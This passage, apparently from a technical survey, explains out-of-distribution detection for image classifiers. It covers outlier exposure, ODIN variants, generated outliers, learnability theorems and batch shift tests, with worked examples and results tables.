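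If every outlier comes from a new class, the score r · m is the probability that the classifier's label is correct. Chow's rule then applies with r · m in place of m, so the system should reject the input when r · m < 1 − c. This is algebraically equivalent to the optimal rule for a mixture of ID inputs and outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend r · m as the safest choice because it still uses the classifier's confidence when r is uninformative.

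An extra class can therefore give the optimal decision, but only if the auxiliary outliers follow the same distribution as the outliers in deployment. The proportion of outliers must also match, or the designer must correct r for the difference. Researchers usually give ID images and outliers equal weight in training, so r needs this correction if outliers make up 1% of deployment inputs.

### What happens between the two sets of examples

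Some inputs resemble neither the ID images nor the auxiliary outliers. If both densities are zero at an input x, the formula for r becomes 0/0, and no training example determines the correct value. The network still outputs a value, because it applies the features it learned from the training examples.

Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest avoiding such gaps by using auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers every possible input. Uniform random noise would cover them all in theory, but r would then rank inputs by their ID density and have all the weaknesses of that score. In practice, a network can tell photographs from noise without learning much about how photographs differ, so noise is a poor substitute for real outliers. A large collection of natural images leaves gaps but requires the network to learn more useful features.

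Another of their experiments shows that these features matter. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary loss that didn't involve outliers, but had it share all layers except the last with a detector that learned to separate CIFAR-10 from auxiliary outliers. Sharing these layers reduced the FPR@95 of the classifier's softmax score from 53% to 29%, averaged over seven sets of test outliers. When the outliers were from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but similar-looking images, it fell only from 60% to 59%.

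### Results on outliers absent from training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reported that *outlier exposure* significantly improved detection on image and text tasks, including detection of anomalies absent from the training data. Much of the later work with small images used 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary collection, until its creators withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. The method's code page offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 images from that collection, which excludes images belonging to the CIFAR classes or to the classes of two scene collections.

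Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated outlier exposure with three auxiliary collections. One of them, OpenImages, contains about nine million varied photographs. The table gives the FPR@95 of CIFAR-10 classifiers against four sets of test outliers.

| Test outliers | No auxiliary outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | OpenImages | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.3% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 0.03% |
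| Faces (CelebA) | 83.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 76.5% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 52.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 60.6% |

When trained with either of the large collections, the classifier detects nearly all the faces and classrooms and most of the house numbers, although its training included none of these datasets. This is strong evidence that a designer does not need samples of the actual outliers. It is weaker evidence that the outliers can be entirely unanticipated, because a collection of millions of varied photographs will include many people and rooms.

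Training on house numbers does little to help a classifier detect other outliers. The classifier in the last column detects almost every SVHN image, but on faces, classrooms and CIFAR-100 it does about as well as one trained without auxiliary outliers. Testing it only on house numbers would not reveal this weakness. House numbers are so easy to tell from animals and vehicles that the network can learn to detect them without learning anything about other outliers.

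In the CIFAR-100 row, OpenImages barely helps, but 80 Million Tiny Images reduces the error by more than half, probably because both CIFAR datasets came from that collection. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed CIFAR images from it before training, but similar images could remain. The auxiliary outliers that work best on near OOD data are therefore those that most closely resemble samples of it.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, exposure to OpenImages made detection slightly worse, raising FPR@95 from 81% to 85%. With an extra class and r as the score, FPR@95 was 94%, close to the 95% expected from random rejection. The same detector accepted 0.07% of new OpenImages photographs.

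The pattern was similar for larger images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier on nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet and used the rest of the dataset as auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure cut FPR@95 from 73% to 0.04% on cars and from 50% to 0.2% on aircraft, but only from 60% to 21% on flowers. This difference is probably due in large part to ImageNet having many vehicle classes and very few flower classes.

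They also describe a study by Roy and co-workers (2021), who wanted a skin disease classifier to flag diseases it had never encountered. As auxiliary outliers, Roy's team used images of other diseases, which differed from both the known diseases and those used to test detection. Giving each auxiliary disease its own label worked much better than putting them all in one "none of these" class. The designers had no samples of the diseases they needed to detect, but they knew the outliers would be skin diseases.

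### Where the transfer stops

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) offers some support for training on a limited set of outliers. It calls it "deceptively reasonable" to think that a classifier trained to separate normal images from outliers will generalise only if the outliers are fully representative. But it finds random natural images "not very informative" for detecting manufacturing defects, and reports difficulties when anomalies are subtle or the normal images are very diverse. A scratched metal part looks much more like an intact one than like a photograph of a dog, so training a network to reject dog photographs does little to help it detect scratches.

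Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597, a collection of small natural images, as the auxiliary outliers. Detection improved on most of their six test sets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The researchers suggest that MNIST differs too much from natural images. Detection depends on how far the test images are from the auxiliary outliers as well as from the ID images, so the digits may not be easy to detect even though they are usually labelled far OOD.

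An experiment with an extra class for outliers shows the limits more clearly. Researchers trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, "none of these". They then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes and used a language model's representations of the class names to measure how close each was in meaning to those used in training. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

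Two classes are a very small sample of possible outliers. Nobody would build a real detector this way, and a broader collection would surely include some small animals. But the experiment does show that the extra class doesn't represent unfamiliarity in general. Li and colleagues consider such a class the most natural fix for a classifier that has no correct answer available, but only when the designer can choose examples that represent the outliers it will encounter in deployment. They doubt that this is possible for self-driving cars, which will encounter something different each time.

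### The effect on familiar classes that look different

Outlier exposure can also harm the classifier. In Li and colleagues' experiment with TIN-597, it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10% on the datasets they tested. Those datasets included pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression.

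The formula for the ideal classifier does not directly predict this loss, because mixing the class probabilities with 1/K leaves their order unchanged as long as r is above zero. But a foggy picture of a dog may look more like an auxiliary outlier than like a clear CIFAR-10 photograph, which would make r small. With two classes and an r of 0.02, class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.508 and 0.492, and a small error in the network's estimates is enough to reverse their order.

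Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, but Bitterwolf and colleagues did not find this loss. In their experiments, outlier exposure changed ID accuracy from 95.2% to 95.1% with OpenImages, and from 94.8% to 95.7% with 80 Million Tiny Images. The loss on ordinary images can therefore be avoided with at least some outlier collections and training settings. Their tables do not include accuracy under covariate shift, so they cannot be used to check the larger loss found there.

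For a hospital that expects to replace its scanner, this side effect may outweigh better detection of new classes. The designer has to know which kind of shift is likely before deciding whether to use outlier exposure, and must exclude images that the classifier should be able to label from the auxiliary outliers.

### Choosing settings with and without outliers

Some detectors use outliers only after the classifier is trained. ODIN, for example, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax. It then changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest softmax output, and uses the new largest output as the score. The pixel change helps because it tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers.

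The best value of ε depends on the outliers. As Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Generalized ODIN*, the original ODIN tried 21 values for each OOD dataset, using an equal mixture of ID images and outliers from that dataset, and kept the value that detected the outliers best. The original Mahalanobis detector similarly fitted the weights it gave to the network's layers to each OOD dataset.

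Hsu and colleagues removed this step. They choose the value of ε that raises the scores of held-out ID images the most, without using any outliers. They also change the last layer so that each logit is a quotient, h_k(x)/g(x). The idea comes from the formula

P(dog, given that the input is ID) = P(dog and ID) / P(ID).

An outlier might have a probability of 0.09 of being an ID dog and 0.10 of being ID at all. The quotient is 0.90, which looks confident even though the numerator is low. Hsu and colleagues hope that h_k will behave like the numerator and g like the denominator, and use the largest h_k as the score. They acknowledge that the structure does not guarantee this behavior. The training loss depends only on the quotient, so different pairs of h_k and g can fit the labels equally well.

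The table gives FPR@95 for several versions, calculated from their reported detection rates. "Tuned" means the designer used samples of the same outliers as in the test.

| ID data | Test outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, not tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, not tuned | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.8% | 51.3% | 9.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 7.6% | 48.1% | 5.0% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
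| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 29.4% | 64.7% | 17.5% | 56.7% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 57.4% | 40.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% | 6.7% |

ODIN usually does much worse without samples of the outliers. In the last row it oddly does better without them, but the tuned figures come from an earlier paper with separately trained networks, so the comparison is not exact. Generalized ODIN does better than both tuned detectors in three of the four rows, without having seen an outlier. A better design can therefore sometimes replace the knowledge that tuning provides.

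Hsu and colleagues then tested what kind of shift their method, Generalized ODIN, detects. They trained a classifier on photographs from 173 classes of DomainNet, which shows the same objects in several styles. Compared with the plain softmax score, Generalized ODIN raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.845 for sketches of the known classes and from 0.788 to 0.969 for very simple drawings. For photographs of new classes, it lowered AUROC from 0.751 to 0.698.

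The method therefore improved detection most under covariate shift, where rejection is least clearly useful, and on new classes it did worse than the simplest score. Choosing its settings required no outliers, but its design still suits some kinds of outlier better than others.

### Outliers from a generator

Another way to train without real outliers is to generate artificial ones. Kimin Lee and co-workers proposed doing this in 2018 with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They added a term to the generator's loss that favours examples on which the classifier is uncertain. The generated examples should then closely surround the ID data, and the classifier trains on them with the same kind of loss as in outlier exposure.

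The method assumes that a classifier uncertain at the boundary of the ID data will also be uncertain beyond it. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) show why this may fail in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They build on the theorem by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks, whose logits eventually change at constant rates as an input moves away from the data.

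Suppose an input moves away from the dogs in a straight line. At a distance of 1 from their centre, the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 4. At a distance of 3, where the generated outliers lie, training has made the two logits equal. If the difference keeps changing at the same rate, the cat logit is 14 higher at a distance of 10, and the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.9999992. Nothing in the training keeps the logits equal beyond the generated outliers.

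With an extra class, the same behaviour helps to detect outliers. If the extra class's logit overtakes the others near the boundary, and the logits keep changing at the same rates beyond it, its lead grows with distance. At a distance of 10 the lead could be 14, and the classifier would label the input "none of these" with high confidence. A network can change these rates beyond the boundary, so this is an intuition, not a guarantee. Vernekar and colleagues say the same of their own argument for the extra class.

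They tested it with two classes of points on a plane, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. The training outliers lay close to the two clouds, while the test outliers came from a square that extended to 50 in every direction. The classifier without an extra class was highly confident about many distant outliers, but the one with the extra class rejected the test outliers. Both methods worked well when the training outliers came from the whole square, so the first classifier had failed because its training outliers covered only the area near the clouds.

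The extra class does not help if the generated examples leave holes in the boundary, as they did in experiments by Vernekar and colleagues. Lee and co-workers had shown a generator that surrounded the data, but Vernekar and colleagues point out that its classifier had already trained on outliers near the boundary, which the generator was supposed to find. When they trained both the classifier and the generator from the start, the generator produced examples close to the data but covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. They expect greater difficulty with images, where the boundary has thousands of dimensions instead of two.

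## Which assumptions make detection learnable

Auxiliary outliers, whether collected or generated, help only if they resemble the outliers that appear in deployment. A learner without auxiliary outliers has to rely on ID samples and some general assumption about where outliers can occur. Learning theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough.

### Learning from ID samples alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their conference paper of 2022, which adapted the standard definition of learnability to this problem. In their setting, the learner knows which pairs of ID and OOD distributions are possible, a set they call the domain space, but not which pair is the true one. It receives n samples from the true ID distribution and none from the OOD distribution. It must then choose a detector h from some class, such as all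 networks of a given size. The risk of h is its overall error rate,

R(h) = (1 − p) · R_in(h) + p · R_out(h),

where p is the share of inputs that are OOD, R_in(h) is the error rate on ID inputs and R_out(h) is the share of outliers that h accepts. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk of any detector in the class, at a rate that holds for every pair in the domain space.

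For the cat-dog classifier, a domain space might pair the same distribution of cats and dogs separately with airplanes, foxes and sofas. The ID samples look the same in all three cases, so a single detector has to do well against each kind of outlier. A designer who knows more about the outliers can leave more pairs out of the domain space.

### Why overlap makes detection unlearnable

ID samples also contain no information about p, so the detector has to work whatever the share of outliers is. Fang and colleagues show that detection is therefore learnable only if, for every pair and every p from 0 up to 1,

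lowest R(h) = (1 − p) · lowest R_in(h) + p · lowest R_out(h),

where each "lowest" is taken over all detectors in the class. In words, it must be possible to come as close as we like to the best result on ID inputs and the best result on outliers with the same detector. If we ignore class labels, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on outliers. The right-hand side is then zero, so some detector must make almost no errors of either kind.

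Overlapping distributions break this condition. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(2, 1). If half of all inputs are outliers, the best detector rejects everything above 1 and misclassifies 16% of inputs. If only 1% are outliers, the best threshold is 3.3. A threshold of 1 would still misclassify 16% of inputs, while accepting everything would misclassify only 1%. A learner that sees only samples from N(0, 1) cannot tell which threshold to use.

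AUROC does not depend on p, but a similar problem arises when the domain space contains more than one OOD distribution. The best possible AUROC is 0.921 against outliers from N(2, 1) and also against outliers from N(−2, 1). If one score achieved 0.921 against both, it would also achieve 0.921 against an equal mixture of the two. But the best score for the mixture, the distance from zero, reaches only 0.855. A learner trained only on samples from N(0, 1) therefore cannot approach the best AUROC in both cases.

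Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable if the domain space contains every possible pair and the class has at least two different detectors. They also note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question.

### Separate distributions and the capacity of the detector

The next assumption is that no input can come from both distributions, which means that their supports (the regions where each can produce inputs) are disjoint. A perfect rule then exists, but a detector of limited capacity may be unable to represent it.

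For example, suppose the class contains only detectors that accept everything below some cut-off. ID inputs are equally likely to be 1 or 3, and every outlier is 2. If half of all inputs are outliers, the best such detector accepts 1 and rejects 2 and 3, with an error rate of 25%. The right-hand side of the condition is zero, so it fails.

Theorists often measure the capacity of a class of detectors by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into accepted and rejected inputs in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension, which normally makes supervised learning possible, doesn't suffice for out-of-distribution detection. They show that detection is unlearnable over all pairs of in-distribution and outlier distributions with disjoint supports under three conditions. The class has a finite VC dimension, it contains a detector that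 rejects x for every input x, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first condition.

They show that for fully connected networks, including those that use the softmax or energy score, some architecture makes detection learnable over all pairs of ID and OOD distributions with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs and a single ID class, the set of detectors must contain nearly every conceivable rule for detection to be learnable, which they take as a reason to use large models.

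Digital images satisfy the finiteness condition, but this has little practical value. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels per channel. If the ID and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, a learner could work by accepting only images identical to one in its training data. It would never accept an outlier, and after enough samples it would have stored almost every image it was likely to see from the ID distribution. With far fewer samples, however, it would reject almost every new ID image.

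### Knowledge of outliers built into the domain space

If a domain space has a finite number of ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the pairs of ID and OOD distributions are "compatible". This means that, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the best result both on ID inputs and on every OOD distribution paired with that ID distribution.

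The theorem is about a finite set of possible distributions that the learner knows in advance, although Fang and colleagues consider this case realistic because researchers have only a finite number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The learner only has to use its samples to identify the true distribution. It can then look up the outliers paired with that distribution and choose a detector that handles them all. It needs no outlier samples because the domain space already describes the outliers.

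Their third positive case requires the density of an equal mixture of ID inputs and outliers to stay between 1/b and b, for some constant b, everywhere in a known, finite region. Detection is then learnable if the class of detectors also has limited capacity and contains a perfect detector for every pair of ID and outlier distributions.

The density limits require outliers to fill all the space that the ID inputs leave empty, because the mixture could not otherwise reach its minimum density there. The outliers' density in that space must be between 2/b and 2b, and they cannot be too concentrated anywhere. A learner can look for the smallest region that contains the ID samples, because any unnecessary space in the region is likely to contain outliers. The density limits are a weaker form of Bishop's assumption that the density of outliers is constant.

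Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a universal detection algorithm and that different scenarios need different algorithms. But each of their positive results covers many OOD distributions at once.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow the learner to return any rule. This removes the limit on detector capacity that might seem to cause the impossibility result for disjoint supports.

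They also distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In *uniform* learning, the desired accuracy determines in advance a sample size that is enough for every pair in the domain space. In *non-uniform* learning, the number of ID samples needed depends on the pair and can't be known in advance. The learner keeps drawing samples as needed, but it must eventually stop by itself and return a detector that is accurate with high probability.

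Even non-uniform learning is impossible if the learner knows only that the supports are disjoint. Suppose that ID inputs are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and let y be any number in that range. In a second case, the ID distribution is the same except for a gap one millionth wide around y, and every outlier equals y. The chance that any of 1,000 samples from the first distribution falls within that gap's range is only about 0.1%, so the learner can hardly ever tell the two cases apart. A narrower gap has the same effect on a larger sample.

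If the learner accepts y with probability q, it accepts about the same share of the outliers in the second pair, so its risk there is at least about p · q. Let λ be its highest expected risk on any pair. Then q can be at most λ/p, and this applies to every possible y. In the first pair, the learner therefore accepts at most a share λ/p of ID inputs on average, which makes its risk at least (1 − p)(1 − λ/p). Since λ must be at least this large, rearranging gives

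λ ≥ p(1 − p).

If 10% of inputs are outliers, no learner can guarantee an expected risk below 9% for all pairs of inlier and outlier distributions with disjoint supports. Accepting every input has a risk of 10%. Garov and Chaudhuri note that the argument also works for distributions with a density, so it does not require all the outliers to be identical.

The same construction disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. They suggested that detection is learnable if the class of detectors is simple enough for supervised learning and, for each pair, contains a detector that is nearly the best on both ID inputs and outliers. In the construction, each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. The class has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a perfect detector for every pair, but a learner cannot tell from ID samples which number to leave out.

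Because every detector fails on some OOD distribution, *GradPCA* (2025) defines ID inputs as those the model can classify correctly and OOD inputs as everything outside their support. This definition is closer to what a designer wants from rejection, but it guarantees only that the two supports are disjoint. A learner still needs some further assumption to find the boundary between them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

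A no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning says that no method can succeed on every possible problem. Garov and Chaudhuri prove one for OOD detection with a fixed sample size. It applies to a domain space that satisfies two conditions:

- For sets of inputs of any size, every way of dividing the set into ID inputs and outliers occurs in some pair.
- If the domain space contains a pair, it also contains every other pair with the same supports, however the probability is distributed within them.

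Suppose a learner gets 1,000 ID samples from a set of 3,000 possible inputs. A random 2,000 of these inputs are ID and the other 1,000 are outliers, with every input equally likely within its group. The learner sees at most 1,000 of the ID inputs, so at least 1,000 remain unseen. It has no way to distinguish these from the 1,000 outliers.

If the learner accepts all the inputs it hasn't seen, it accepts every outlier and has a risk of p. If it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the ID inputs and has a risk of at least (1 − p)/2. Treating some unseen inputs differently from others cannot improve on the better of these options on average. The argument works for any sample size, so no uniform learner can guarantee an expected risk below

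the smaller of p and (1 − p)/2.

If a fraction p of inputs are outliers, accepting every input has risk p. When p is at most one third, no detector trained on a fixed number of samples can guarantee a lower risk across the whole domain space.

### Accepting inputs close to a training example

Detection becomes possible if every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner accepts an input if it is within τ of at least one training example and rejects it otherwise. Because the training examples are ID inputs, no outlier is within τ of them, so the learner rejects every outlier and can err only by rejecting ID inputs.

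Suppose ID inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, τ is 0.1 and the learner has 1,000 samples. The range divides into ten cells of width 0.1. If a cell contains a training example, the learner accepts everything in that cell, so false alarms can occur only in cells without one.

If a new ID input falls in a particular cell with probability q, the probability that all n training examples miss the cell and a new input falls in it is q(1 − q)^n. This is at most 1/(e · n), whatever q is. Adding up the ten cells limits the expected false alarm rate to

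10 / (e · 1,000) ≈ 0.4%.

The bound holds for every ID distribution on this range. If the inputs are spread evenly, the actual rate is far lower, because the chance that a given cell is empty is about 10^−46.

The learner can fix its sample size in advance only if the ID inputs lie within a known, bounded range. Otherwise, the inputs could be scattered over any number of distant places, and the no-free-lunch theorem would apply. Non-uniform learning, where the required sample size depends on the distribution, still works without this bound. The learner never accepts an outlier, so it only has to check its false alarm rate on fresh ID samples and add training examples until the rate is low enough.

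The number of cells grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, each cell's diagonal can be at most 0.1, so its sides can be at most about 0.032. Filling the unit cube then requires about 10^15 cells, and the same bound of 0.4% would need about 10^17 samples. Distances are also larger in ten dimensions, so it may be fairer to increase τ in proportion to the cube's diagonal, but that still leaves 10^10 cells.

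However, only cells where ID inputs occur matter. If all the ID inputs lie on the diagonal of the ten-dimensional cube, 32 short segments cover them, and with 1,000 samples the expected false alarm rate is at most 1.2%. This doesn't require knowing in advance that the inputs lie on a line. It may help explain why distance-based detectors can work on a classifier's features, which often vary in only a few directions, although such features may also leave outliers close to the ID inputs. Fang and colleagues also show that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible risk when outliers are at least τ away, provided the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region and the ID classes are learnable.

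### What happens when τ is wrong

Setting τ too high has very different effects from setting it too low. Suppose ID inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and all outliers are at 1.07, but the designer sets τ to 0.1. With 1,000 samples, the largest training example will be close to 1, so the learner will accept every outlier. The false alarm rate will be practically zero, and the designer won't be able to detect the problem from ID data.

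If the designer instead sets τ to 0.001, the learner detects every outlier but also rejects about 14% of ID inputs. The designer can measure this rejection rate on ID data and collect more samples to reduce it. A cautious lower limit for τ is therefore enough, but the lower it is, the more samples the learner needs.

A learner could avoid choosing τ by slowly shrinking its acceptance distance as it receives more samples. For any given pair of distributions with disjoint supports, both error rates would approach zero. This doesn't contradict Garov and Chaudhuri's impossibility result, because the learner can never determine from ID samples whether its distance is already small enough. In their framework, the assumption about τ lets the learner stop sampling with an error guarantee.

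### Smooth densities and convex regions

Garov and Chaudhuri also examine assumptions that do not require a gap between ID inputs and outliers. One is that the density of the outliers is smooth, in the sense of being Hölder continuous: its values at any two points x and y differ by at most C · |x − y|^γ, for known constants C and γ. If the ID and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, the outlier density is zero at every ID input and can rise only gradually with distance from those inputs.

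For example, let ID inputs cover the range from 0 to 1 and set C and γ to 1. The density of the outliers is then at most 0.05 at a distance of 0.05 from that range. A learner that accepted everything within 0.05 of the range would accept at most 0.25% of outliers. The assumption fails for a broken camera that sends the same black frame every time, because all the outliers are at a single point.

Another option is to assume that the ID density is smooth. Few ID inputs then lie near the outliers, so the learner can accept only regions that contain enough training examples. This requires no knowledge of the outliers except that their support is disjoint from the ID support. But a finite sample cannot confirm that the density is smooth, because it would also miss the narrow gap in the impossibility proof.

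A third possibility is that the ID inputs fill a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. The learner then accepts the smallest convex region that contains its training examples. In one dimension, this is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, and the expected false alarm rate is at most 2/(n + 1) with n examples, or about 0.2% with 1,000.

In two dimensions, the rule can fail badly when nearly all ID inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the region around any finite sample leaves out almost all of the edge. Garov and Chaudhuri exclude such cases by requiring the ID distribution to have a density, but the learner still cannot choose its sample size in advance.

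The table summarises their results. Every row assumes disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | What the learner accepts | Learnable without a fixed sample size? | Learnable with a fixed sample size, if the ID range is bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| Outliers are more than τ away | Inputs within τ of a training example | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth OOD density | Small cells that contain a training example | Yes | Yes |
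| Smooth ID density | Small cells that contain enough training examples | Yes | Yes |
| Convex ID region, two or more dimensions | The convex region around the training examples | No | No |
| Convex ID region and an ID density, two or more dimensions | The convex region around the training examples | Yes | No |

Convexity is a poor assumption for raw photographs. Averaging the pixels of a cat photograph and a dog photograph produces a double exposure, not an ordinary picture of either animal. Convexity may be more reasonable for a few physical measurements or for some learned features.

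These results concern detection alone. A system can reject outliers first and then classify the remaining inputs without losing accuracy if the supports are disjoint, but this order can lose accuracy if they overlap. In an example by Garov and Chaudhuri, 40% of inputs are outliers, and the rest are split equally between two classes that are indistinguishable from each other and from the outliers. Each input is more likely to be ID than OOD, so the detector accepts everything. The classifier must then guess between the classes, and the total error rate is 70%, compared with 60% if the system rejected everything.

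### Does knowing τ count as anticipating the outliers?

The learner that uses τ does not need samples of outliers or a list of their classes. With a suitable distance measure, it rejects airplanes, sofas and objects nobody has thought of. If anticipating an outlier means having samples or a description of it, Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results contradict the claim that rejection helps only with anticipated inputs.

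But part of the guarantee is true by construction, because the learner rejects everything more than τ from its training examples and so must detect any outlier beyond that distance. The mathematical work is in limiting false alarms, which involve only ID inputs. Whether the outliers that reach a deployed model are that far away is an empirical question.

Sometimes a designer can justify τ without knowing much about the outliers. Suppose a laboratory value always lies between 3 and 6, and the designer worries about misplaced decimal points. Such an error produces a value between 0.3 and 0.6 or between 30 and 60, which is at least a factor of 5 outside the normal range. A detector with that margin also catches faults the designer didn't consider, such as a wrong unit or a failing sensor, if they move the value as far.

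Photographs are harder because pixel distances are only weakly related to what a picture shows. A designer can use distances between features instead, but then τ depends on how the network represents the outliers. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features barely separated dogs from the ID images. That feature space probably had no useful τ, and a designer could not have learned this from ID images alone.

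*Geometry over Density* (2026) describes a detector that uses two features from a diffusion model and assumes that ID images form a compact cluster with the outliers outside it. This assumption can hold for one kind of outlier and fail for another. The paper reports that images from other domains had clearly different features, but with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC was only 0.547, so the features hardly separated the two.

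*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) gives another recent guarantee, which assumes that outliers score at least Δ higher on average than ID inputs, where a higher score means a less familiar input. If the network's ID scores have a standard deviation of σ, a threshold halfway across the gap keeps the false alarm rate to at most 4σ²/Δ², which vanishes as σ approaches zero. The theorem states that the whole detection risk vanishes, but the proof bounds only false alarms. If some outliers had the average ID score and an equal number scored 2Δ higher, the average gap would be Δ, but the detector would still miss half the outliers.

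The assumption about outliers also affects which features a detector should use. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives features from an assumed OOD distribution and finds that different assumptions lead to different ways of shaping them. A designer who adopts an existing detector without explicitly choosing an assumption may therefore be relying on someone else's.

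Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their positive results do not fully explain why detectors do well on many benchmarks. They suspect that the definition of learnability is too demanding, because it requires a learner to do well on even the worst pair in the domain space. Nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a particular detector. They suggest studying average performance, though that would require an assumption about how likely each pair is. They also suggest giving the learner a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, which it could use to estimate the share of outliers.

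## What unlabelled deployment data add, and inputs chosen by an adversary

The operator of a deployed classifier can usually store the many inputs it receives. Even without labels, these inputs are samples from the current deployment distribution, so the designer no longer has to foresee the outliers. However, this only works after some outliers have arrived.

### Small shifts become visible in a batch

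Suppose a score follows N(0, 1) on ID inputs, and an ageing camera raises its mean by 0.2. A detector that rejects single images scoring above 1.645 has 5% false alarms and rejects only 7.4% of the images from the aged camera. The operator can instead average the scores of n images, which reduces the standard deviation to 1/√n and makes the same shift easier to detect as n grows. Each row of the table uses an alarm threshold that gives 5% false alarms.

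| Images in the batch | Standard deviation of the average | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.645 | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 99% |

Nobody knows the ID distribution exactly, so the operator uses a two-sample test to compare the batch with held-out ID inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one class, among other changes.

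Tests on raw pixels did poorly with small batches, so most methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method overall used the existing classifier's softmax outputs. It ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten outputs and raised an alarm if any p-value fell below 0.05/10, a threshold that corrects for running ten tests. The table shows how often it detected shifts of different strengths.

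| Shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

As with any score, the images can change without changing the distribution of the softmax outputs. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless an adversary produces them, and they do not offer their method as a defence against adversaries.

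### What a shift test leaves open

An operator cannot tell from an alarm which inputs to reject. In the camera example, every score rose by 0.2. If a tenth of the scores had instead risen by 2, the average would also have risen by 0.2, and a batch of 400 would have triggered the alarm about 98% of the time. The operator could not distinguish the two cases from the average, but rejecting single images would work much better in the second, where 64% of the affected images would exceed the threshold of 1.645.

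Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot determine whether a particular input is OOD. They suggest training a second classifier to separate the new inputs from the old ones and showing the operator the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. Batch tests are also weaker when few inputs change. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best test detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when few inputs change.

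A shift alarm is also weak evidence that accuracy has dropped. In one experiment, the training photographs showed objects from one range of angles and the new ones showed them from the opposite side. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The tests even found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently.

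Rabanser and colleagues propose checking whether a shift is harmful by labelling the inputs that look most clearly new and comparing the classifier's answers with those labels. In their experiments, this required labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs. Techapanurak and Okatani address the surveillance camera example by estimating the classifier's error rate on each incoming batch, and their approach can incorporate any OOD detection method.

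### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use unlabelled deployment inputs to decide which individual inputs to reject. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled examples from a deployment distribution Q, which can be anything. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. A PQ learner must keep two rates low at once:

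- the share of inputs from P that it rejects, which is the false alarm rate
- the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and mislabels

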